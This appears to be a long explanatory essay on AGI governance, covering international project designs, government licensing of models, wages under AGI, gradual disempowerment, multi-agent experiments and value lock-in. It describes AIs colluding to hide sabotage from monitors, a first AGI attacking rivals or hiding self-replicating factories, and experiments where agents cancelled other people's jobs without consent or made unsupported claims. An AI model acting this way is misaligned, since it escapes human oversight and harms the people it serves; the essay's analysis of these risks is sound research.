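Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, shows that countries can set up a joint project quickly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964, after two years of work. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed allied votes worth another 12.5%. The United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later in return for favourable terms at the start. The satellite network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%.

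Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would include the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other founders would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Members would need the project's permission for any training run outside it that used more than 10^27 calculations, about twice what Grok 4 used. The project would pay one or more existing companies to build AGI.

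The United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy some of that 23%, but only countries could vote. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

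The second condition, that six of the nine founders agree, could matter more than the first. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted in votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 68%. It would then have more than two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the second condition would restrain it.

The design therefore includes physical checks. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the datacentres. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. However, a computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. If the United States could copy the weights while they were decrypted, it could run the model on chips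 that the other founders couldn't switch off, and the checks would fail.

The United States might also refuse to join. It had the technology to build the satellites alone, but to build AGI it depends on allies for advanced chips. Those allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. Forethought accepts that such threats seem far-fetched now, but thinks they would be more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close. China could join later but wouldn't be a founder, and it might prefer to race.

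The 2026 note tentatively ranks this plan above a US-only project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project. This is more favourable to centralisation than the 2024 guess, but the two notes aren't direct opposites, because the earlier one considered any kind of merger while the later one describes a version with foreign checks on American power. The later note still raises the concern that its plan would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the group doesn't currently plan to continue most of this work.

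### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. Either way, he wants foreign governments and ordinary investors to own part of any such company, so that they have less reason to sabotage it. He considers today's system a rough version of his proposal, since anyone can already buy shares in Google's parent company. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would bring the industry closer to that proposal.

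However, owning shares doesn't necessarily bring much influence. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying one, ten and 1,000 votes per share, the last of which could go to founders. If 90% of the shares were in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, the third class would have 85% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally distribute votes widely too, but founders would then have to accept losing control.

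He also argues that his plan is fairer than a national project. He compares their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If every American owned an equal part of a national project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is small, and both plans would leave most people with little or nothing unless governments taxed the profits and shared them out.

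*Open Global Investment*, an online guide to the plan, lists several objections. One, from Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, is that the plan would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could raise taxes on very large gains, but shouldn't confiscate what people earned under the existing rules. In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he added that the plan contains a "dual veto", because a project would need the approval of both the company and its government, whereas a national project would need only the government's.

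The plan would fail if foreign investors expected the host government to seize the company or cut them off. Bostrom suggests placing some datacentres abroad and giving a group of countries cryptographic keys. The datacentres would run only while enough of those countries sent regular signals, so several countries could resist a seizure by withholding their signals together, but no single country could shut the datacentres down. A government worried about its security might never allow this.

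### How far US government control has gone

The US government hasn't merged the American developers, but in 2026 it began to decide who could use their newest models. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for giving the government early access to frontier models. According to Lawfare, he cancelled an earlier signing ceremony after David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly intervened. The version he signed twelve days later cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30.

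The system soon looked less voluntary. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, one of two Anthropic models the government forced off the market that month. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. The company said this restriction shouldn't become the long-term default.

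Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary licensing system in practice, as does the liberal Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes interventions without clear rules in individual companies. The administration reportedly finished a framework for the system in August but didn't publish it, and The Information reported in November that it was still refusing to release details.

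Commentators also disagree about the motive for the action against Fable. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes it to security fears, while Transformer suspects that the administration wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Without published rules, outsiders can't easily tell which is right. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider habit of governing through broad executive discretion.

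This kind of control concentrates power in one administration, which can hold back any company's model and choose who gets it first. The companies still compete, so they still have reasons to hurry. Such control also makes Bostrom's plan harder to promote abroad, because a foreign investor could own part of an American AI company and still lose access to its best model overnight.

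## Competition among many AGIs after they are built

If governments don't merge the developers and no developer pulls far ahead, several companies and countries will have AGI at about the same time and sell its services to millions of customers. Even if none of them conquers the others and every AGI does what its owner wants, competition could threaten people's incomes and their control over the companies and governments around them.

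### What copying does to wages

An employer has no reason to pay a person more than an AI would cost for the same work. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and an AI can do an hour of that work for $10. A firm that keeps paying $30 will lose customers to firms that use the AI, so bookkeepers have to accept about $10 or change jobs. If the cost of the AI halves every year, it will be about 60 cents after four years. Earlier machines also took over tasks, but people could move to tasks that the machines couldn't do. An AGI could do the new tasks too, and a company can make more copies of it as soon as it has the chips to run them.

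The cost might not keep falling, though. A chip that is doing the accounts can't design drugs at the same time, so its rental price depends on what else it could earn. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a model around this. Eventually AGI does all the work that growth depends on, and in the simplest version output is:

Y = A × (Q + E × H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the number of workers, E is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and A is the value of what one unit of computing power produces. Hiring a person frees E units for something else, so a worker earns A × E. The table assumes H = 100, A = $50,000 a year and E = 1.

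| Computing power (Q) | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

The economy grows 50-fold while wages stay the same. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as writing novels, but it can't pay more than A × E either, because an AI would be cheaper above that wage. Restrepo finds that wages end up higher on average than before AGI, even though workers' share of income approaches zero. This assumes that E settles at a fixed level. If better software kept reducing E, wages would fall too.

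The share could take a long time to become tiny. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing capacity of those computers. But an AGI might need far less computing power than a brain does.

Wages could also fall below what a person needs to live on. A taxi driver needs a car, and if AI drivers earn more per car, the AIs' owners can outbid human drivers for cars. The blog post *wages under superintelligence* argues that AI could price people out of capital of all kinds and leave them with only what they can earn without it. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* finds such a collapse highly plausible in the long run, when technological progress slows and the scarce resources are land and energy, which investment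 can't create.

Human work might keep its value for longer if it is hard for machines to copy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions so that physical tasks need much more computing power than mental ones. People could then keep doing some essential physical work for a long time, and workers would keep a share of a growing economy.

People might also stop wanting more machine-made goods. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers someone whose satisfaction from machine-made goods (K) and human services (L) is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L). If L stays at 1, the formula implies that human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when it is 5 and 99% when it is 10, because by then another machine-made product adds almost nothing to the person's satisfaction. Forethought still expects labour's share to approach zero. The example applies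 only if people run out of new products to want and won't accept an AI in place of a human waiter or nurse.

### Copied minds and rising populations

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies standard economics to a world of brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and works like them. Once companies have scanned about 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs, and have found enough ways to tweak the ems, almost all wages fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware. Many ems are temporary copies that do a short task and then end. The economy might double every few weeks, and biological humans live comfortably on its margins.

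Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which now looks wrong. But his argument about wages depends only on workers being cheap to copy. In his scenario, the share of income going to wages rises because ems are paid. If the workers are instead AIs that companies own, that money goes to the companies' shareholders.

Bostrom made that second case in *Superintelligence*, in a chapter that compares workers to horses (summarised in *Superintelligence 17*, from the book's online reading group). Carriages made horses more useful for a long time, until cars replaced them. If AI is cheap, regulation is light and property rights are secure, people's wages fall to about the price of an AI substitute and capital earns practically all the income.

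Bostrom also warned about population growth. Suppose a country divides $1 trillion a year equally among its ten million citizens, giving each $100,000. If it then grants citizenship to a million AIs whose number doubles every month, there will be about a billion AIs after ten months, and each citizen will get less than $1,000. A rule that whoever makes a copy must provide for it would prevent this. *Superintelligence 18*, which covers the next part of the chapter, adds that if AIs can suffer or flourish, their welfare might matter more than that of the relatively few humans. The AIs might live much like slaves, and owners might select those that like living that way.

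### Living on capital or transfers

Low wages needn't make people poor. In the last row of the wage table, a 10% tax on output would give each of the 100 workers $500,000 a year, ten times the wage. People who own shares could do well without the tax. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan interprets Hanson's forecast to mean that intelligent machines earn only their subsistence, while humans live far above it because they own land, capital and robots.

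The economist Tyler Cowen is more hopeful about work. In remarks the reading group quotes, he predicts that people who work well with machines will become extremely rich and pay others for personal service. These service workers could do fairly well, but their incomes would depend on the tastes of a wealthy minority.

Shares protect only those who have them before wages fall, which is why some people propose giving every 18-year-old a portfolio that they can't immediately sell. Even people who own shares might fall behind. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them with the landowners of the Industrial Revolution, whom factory owners quickly overtook because factories earned more than land and were easier to expand. A landowner whose estate doubled in value while the factories grew a hundredfold was richer than before but much less important. The same could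 happen to someone who owns a house and some ordinary shares when AGI arrives.

### Companies that run themselves

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a darker story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies sell AI assistants to managers, who find that the assistants can do almost all of a manager's job. Companies that keep human managers make decisions more slowly and lose business. Automated firms in mining, construction and power begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web, and eventually they can operate without anyone else.

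For a long time, the web supplies people with many cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies aren't preserving what humans need, they depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, until no one can survive.

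Critch tells three versions of the story, which all end the same way because competition to produce more drives each one. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand better reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Those countries boom, and the rest have to copy them or fall behind.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to talk the whole group into going elsewhere than to keep one person away. Similarly, correcting one company's AI wouldn't stop the production web, because another company would take that company's place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the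 competitive pressure as well as make each AI safe.

### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why governments and markets might let something like this happen. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice help too, but they also get much of their force from people's usefulness.

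| System | How it depends on people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour earns about 60% of US output, and consumers buy about 70% of it | Income goes to AI and its owners, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people need |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that destroys its followers tends to die out | AIs can create and spread ideas whether or not those ideas are good for people |
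| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Governments can tax AI companies and automate offices and armies |

In each case, people have good local reasons to go along. A student who expects AI to take over accounting will study something else, and firms will stop training accountants, so the economy comes to need AI sooner than it otherwise would. A government that keeps human officials may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue and have less need to please their citizens.

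A cultural example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even another company's model behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because AIs could easily reproduce it.

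Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or the government does. In the severe one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

Each system could also make the others worse. If AI companies get most of the income, they can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising. If the state taxes those companies and pays everyone an allowance, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure AI's share of output and of major business decisions. They also suggest taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing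 the whole process.

### Why people might keep control

If a company's AI really served its shareholders, it would presumably warn them that the company was helping to make the planet uninhabitable. It could also seek a deal with other companies' AIs, which would have the same reason to make one. On this view, the production web is mostly a problem of misaligned AI, and a developer that solved alignment would have solved most of it.

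But a board might tell its AI to stop checking decisions with the board, because the checks were slowing the company down and rivals had already abandoned theirs. How much this matters depends on how much it costs to look after people. Suppose one company reinvests all its profit and doubles in size each year. A second gives people 1% of its annual profit, and a third lets people review its decisions, which halves its profit.

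| Company | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Reinvests everything | 1,024 |
| Gives away 1% of profit | 974 |
| Loses half its profit to human review | 58 |

Competition would hardly hurt the second company, so an automated economy could afford to support people generously. But competition would severely hurt the third. People may therefore keep their income much more easily than their control, unless the law requires every company to accept the same review.

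Governments can pass such laws and tax AI companies, though a country that taxed or regulated AI heavily might lose business to one that didn't, as in Critch's third version. The comparison with oil states gives some reason for hope. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards, which suggests that it matters who controls the government when the new income arrives. However, even Norway still needs its citizens to work and serve in the army.

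Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In its feedback loops, each loss of influence leads to another, but real losses also provoke strikes, protests and new political movements. People also react to what they expect, so the largest upheaval could come before AGI does. The protests against American datacentres are a small example.

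This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that people would win. Strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear, so an early reaction would have a much better chance than a late one. Jedlička also thinks major social conflict is likely, and a conflict over AI could itself do great damage.

### Rival AIs as checks on each other

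Other writers think having many AGIs would make people safer. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "AGI" only for systems that plan strategically and seek power. Suppose each has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one takes over, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are 100 and none takes over, about ten should share those values. People could also form coalitions with some of the others, as small countries do with large ones.

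The benefit depends on the AGIs failing independently. With 100 independent chances, the probability that none is aligned is about 1 in 38,000. If every developer uses the same training method and it fails the same way each time, the probability is 90%. Developers copy each other's methods, so the true probability could be much higher than 1 in 38,000. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that a long war between AGIs could kill human bystanders, and they prefer many AGIs only if such wars are rare.

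Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technology, makes a broader case for having many projects in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. A single project could lock in the wrong values, attract ruthless people to its leadership or fail everywhere at once. With many projects, outsiders can search each system for faults, and one project's mistake needn't ruin everyone. One model is Eric Drexler's idea of comprehensive AI services, in which many specialised systems each do a limited task. Together they could do everything an AGI could, including research on better AI, without any one system having broad goals of its own.

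Duettmann wants people to build defences in advance. One example is seL4, a small operating-system core that lets each part of a computer use only what its task requires, so that a hacker who breaks into one part can't reach the rest. Mathematicians have proved that this isolation works, and autonomous vehicles running seL4 withstood a test by military hackers. In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, similarly argued for speeding up technologies that mainly protect people, such as better air filters against disease.

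These checks would fail if the AIs worked together against people. Suppose AIs from three companies inspect a fourth company's AI, and each has an 80% chance of noticing sabotage. At least one will notice it 99.2% of the time if they work independently, but none will report it if they have agreed to keep quiet. Drexler has argued that AIs with different designs, knowledge and tasks would find it hard to collude, which is another reason to avoid using copies of one model everywhere.

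Some of the tools that would help AIs cooperate on people's behalf could also help them collude. Duettmann describes AIs that read each other's code to check that the others will keep their promises. Two governments' AIs could use this to uphold a peace treaty, or to divide power between themselves, as Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 do in *AI 2027*. People would need to be able to inspect the AIs' agreements as well as the AIs.

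### Attack and defence

For several AGIs to check each other, the later ones have to survive the first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first power-seeking AGI attacks potential rivals as soon as it can. A single winner emerges if:

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is the time between the start of the first AGI and the start of the second. If both need the same time to become powerful, that time does not affect the result. The table treats the times as uncertain by a few days. Its first and last rows are the paper's examples, and the middle row applies the same method to a case in between.

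| Average lag | Average time to attack | Average time to defend | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6 days | 3 days | Nearly 100% |
| 15 days | 20 days | 3 days | 32% |
| 15 days | 30 days | 3 days | 0.3% |

Today's leading developers are months apart. If that gap remained when AGI arrived, the second AGI would survive only if an effective attack also took months to prepare. The model's assumption of an immediate attack is pessimistic, and the model leaves out human governments, which could defend themselves before the second AGI existed.

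In cybersecurity, attackers tend to have the advantage when neither side invests much. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker uses. If the defender's AIs find and fix 99, the attacker's one flaw has a 1% chance of still working. Cheap AI labour could therefore favour defenders of software, if they start early and people install the fixes. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against, because one engineered virus could spread among billions of people, whom governments would have to protect.

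Keeping everyone safe would be much harder if very many people had AGI. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance each year of trying a catastrophic attack. With nine owners, the current number of nuclear powers, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 0.9%. With 1,000 owners the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 at least one attempt is almost certain. Good defences could stop most attempts, but with that many owners they would have to work practically every time.

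*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that AGIs that obey their owners would make this worse. One owner could order an AGI to hide, build factories that reproduce themselves, make itself more intelligent and strike before anyone else did. According to the essay, a handful of governments with AGI might survive for a while, as the nuclear powers have, but an ever-growing number of owners would not. The plan wouldn't be easy to carry out, because an owner with a few chips would be competing against companies and governments that had millions, and whose AGIs could look for the hidden factories. The plan becomes more plausible if a small head start in intelligence grows quickly, or if the attacker wants only to destroy.

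Asya Bergal, writing for AI Impacts, worries that many people could build unsafe AGI before anyone built a safe one, because small teams soon reproduce what large ones do. Even if safe AGI came first, it might not be able to protect people from unsafe ones. Having more developers shortens the lags between them, which makes it harder for one AGI to defeat the rest, but it also adds potential attackers. A few well-guarded AGIs would avoid the worst of both problems, but only as long as copying and theft didn't create many more.

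### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how today's AI agents behave in groups, though nobody can test a world of AGIs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, each had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

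The instructions called for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Catching that many would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran most versions about 30 times. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model, than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models.

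In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the safety goal was to avoid misinformation. Teams again did worse, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So a developer can't assume that better models make safer teams, or that a team that is safe at one task will be safe at another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task. Neither reviewing each other's work nor having a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge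 of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

These agents shared a goal, whereas rival AGIs would serve different owners. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to that situation by testing five models in 77 scenarios where people with different needs shared something scarce. It compared one agent that served everybody with a group in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

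| Task | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | Patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth kind of task, such as ordering food for a group, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. Some failures came from inactivity. The proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% when groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16. Other failures came from agents interfering with other people's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back these jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this,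 but groups of them made unsupported claims about people in 58% of the runs where they arranged meals and trips, according to an AI judge that the researchers hadn't checked against human judgements.

Better rules often helped. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 group's success from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. For group orders, the best fix was software that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. Letting only a lead agent check out made little difference.

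*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that agents can fail to coordinate even when their goals don't conflict. Nine agents had to choose between two services, A and B, and could complete at most eight jobs if they split up correctly. When they learned that A was working again, all nine sometimes chose A and left B idle. They had the same instructions and couldn't see each other's choices, so they tended to reason alike. Relying on 100 AGIs that all use the same training method would risk the same problem on a larger scale.

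The experiments support one premise of the pessimists, that a group can do harm even when each member behaves well alone. In most other ways, they are weak evidence about AGI. The agents were much less capable than AGI would be, worked on short tasks and couldn't use their gains to become more powerful. The researchers also chose tasks in which the agents couldn't satisfy everyone, and none of the three experiments tested whether AIs would collude against people or attack each other.

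The remedies may be harder to transfer to competing AGIs than the failures. In each experiment, the researchers could appoint a leader, rewrite the instructions or change the software for every agent at once. Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to do this when agents belonging to different people meet. A government could set common rules for competing companies, but competing governments would first have to agree on who should write and enforce them.

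## Which arrangements could last for centuries

If competing governments agreed on rules for AGI, or if one of them imposed its own, those rules could outlast every earlier political order. Lock-in happens when an institution, value or distribution of power becomes nearly impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it in terms of predictability, as a shift from many possible long-run outcomes to only a few likely ones. The world can keep changing after lock-in, but within a narrower range. For example, a world dominated by China and one dominated by the United States might each change governments many times and never come to resemble each other.

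### Why AGI could keep a regime in power

Past regimes depended on people who died, changed their minds or refused orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could avoid these problems and pursue the same goals for millions of years, or even trillions. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarises how this could work. A dominant power would write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it. The AGI would control the army and police, which by then would consist of AIs and robots. The regime would store copies of the original AGI in many places and reload them to check that the working versions still had the same goals as they learned and changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

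Computers can preserve the original AGI almost perfectly. Suppose it is the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 12 trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about 12 million errors a year. But if nine computers that fail independently each kept a copy, compared them every year and corrected each bit by majority vote, the chance of even one lasting error in a million years would be less than two in a billion.

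AGI could also make surveillance much cheaper. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people. An AGI could read every message itself, and a regime with robot police wouldn't have to rely, as the Soviet coup plotters did in 1991, on people who might refuse orders. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) suggested that surveillance and mind control could make a world order permanently stable.

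A ruler might not need to force anyone to obey. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later regime could design its AI subjects, and perhaps its human ones, to support it, so it would have little reason to watch them. People might also alter their own minds. Religious zealots could give themselves a faith that no evidence could change, and others might do something similar under social pressure.

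A regime could start with much weaker control and still achieve lock-in. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for ten years, then uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If the government has a 10% chance of falling in each period, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the risk instead halves each time, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Lock-in therefore depends on whether the government can keep reducing the risk.

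MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be. He expects most of that reduction to come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### What could undo lock-in

The plan assumes that people can make an AGI reliably pursue the goals they intended. If they specify the wrong goals, nine perfect copies will preserve the mistake. A constitution that gave every person one vote would need a rule for whether a million copies of one mind count as a million people. Its drafters could leave such cases to the AGI, but then the regime would depend on how the AGI judged situations that nobody had tested.

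Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stable values. His review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values, and that software can last forever in principle but tends to stop working well as people modify it. Regularly checking an AGI against the original answers part of this objection, because firms have no original to reload. But these checks don't show that an AGI could keep applying old goals sensibly in a world unlike the one it was trained in.

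People without weapons or useful labour would find it difficult to rebel, but the AI enforcers might rebel. If they were copies of one model, a hidden flaw could turn them all against the constitution at once. Using different models would reduce this danger but make it harder to keep their goals the same.

Outside shocks are probably a smaller problem. MacAskill expects advanced technology to predict or manage most natural disasters, and inventions would stop upsetting the political order once there was little left to invent. Hanson notes that even a lasting regime on Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which matters for a claim about trillions of years but hardly for one about centuries. The other objections are also weaker over a few centuries, because goals have less time to drift.

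Hanson is more worried about attempts to prevent lock-in. MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would stay safe and debate its values, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible. A central authority strong enough to protect that debate might also be able to lock in its own values.

Lock-in could also happen without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence people, people influence AI, and AI influences institutions. In this mathematical model, values can converge on a consensus that is worse for most or all of the groups. If developers train the AI on their own constitution, it keeps pulling groups towards the same values, even when people have little direct influence on each other. The model shows how such a loop could work but doesn't measure how strong it is in practice.

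### One power, one agreement or a lasting balance

| End state | How it could arise | What would keep it in place | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power rules | It conquers its rivals or outgrows them | AGI that enforces its rules and stops new rivals | A split among the rulers, or a flaw in the AGI |
| One order by agreement | Rivals sign a treaty or merge their AIs | Armed AIs on every side that obey the agreement | A member that secretly keeps some AIs outside it |
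| Several powers in balance | Nobody can afford to conquer anyone else | Defence that stays much cheaper than attack | An invention that favours attackers |

The first two would be singletons if the central authority could control things such as taxation and territory and prevent threats to its own supremacy. Bostrom's term covers a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and even a moral code that everyone enforces. A singleton could contain many groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and might do little except prevent war.

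In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies had grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. A singleton could stop arms races and prevent harmful kinds of competition that no single country could stop. But if it went bad, everyone would suffer. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better, but none of this would be possible with only one government in the world.

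MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, even if no small group seizes control. He thinks a dictator would be more likely than most people to be sadistic or ruthless, and wouldn't have to listen to opposing arguments. But a dictator could later choose to give up power, so even a dictatorship wouldn't completely settle the future.

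Under a treaty, each country could keep its own government. The countries would build their police and military AIs to obey it, much as the rival AIs in *AI 2027* build Consensus-1 to enforce their own treaty. Each country would need to understand the other's AIs well enough to check their goals. A treaty could be much narrower than a world constitution. For example, it could ban certain weapons and leave everything else open.

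A lasting balance of power would require defence to keep its advantage over attack, which it has never done for long. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defence still had the advantage once nothing important was left to invent, borders might never move again. Each country could then lock in its own rules, good or bad, and its share of resources.

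### Why one organisation could run everything

Large organisations have many advantages over small ones, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. They don't grow forever, partly because people in them have different aims, hide information and need supervision. These coordination costs tend to grow faster than the number of people. The table shows an invented company whose output per worker rises by 10% each time it doubles in size.

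| Workers | Output per worker | Coordination cost per worker | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| 2,000 | $110,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 4,000 | $121,000 | $20,000 | $101,000 |
| 8,000 | $133,000 | $40,000 | $93,000 |

This company does best with about 4,000 workers. Without coordination costs, it would keep doing better as it grew. Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AGI would remove almost all the coordination costs that come from differences in values, because every worker could be an AI that shared the chief executive's values. Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy if efficiency is all that matters. Some countries might therefore put all their industry under a single AGI and outcompete countries that refused.

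*What fully automated firms will look like* uses Google as a hypothetical example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee about 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, check every piece of code and answer every customer.

The argument is strongest for problems such as lazy or dishonest staff, and weaker for problems that persist even when workers share the same goal, such as the diffusion of responsibility in the experiments with AI teams. Better systems may fix this, but a country with only one planner would still have no competitor to reveal its mistakes. Many people once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets too. A less efficient country could also survive, especially if it has nuclear weapons, although its share of the world's resources might shrink.

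### How two AIs could merge their goals

Two AIs with different owners would start with different goals, but they might adopt a shared one. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed that such AIs jointly build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they own. Each would need to check the new AI only while they were building it, which should be easier than checking the code an existing rival is running.

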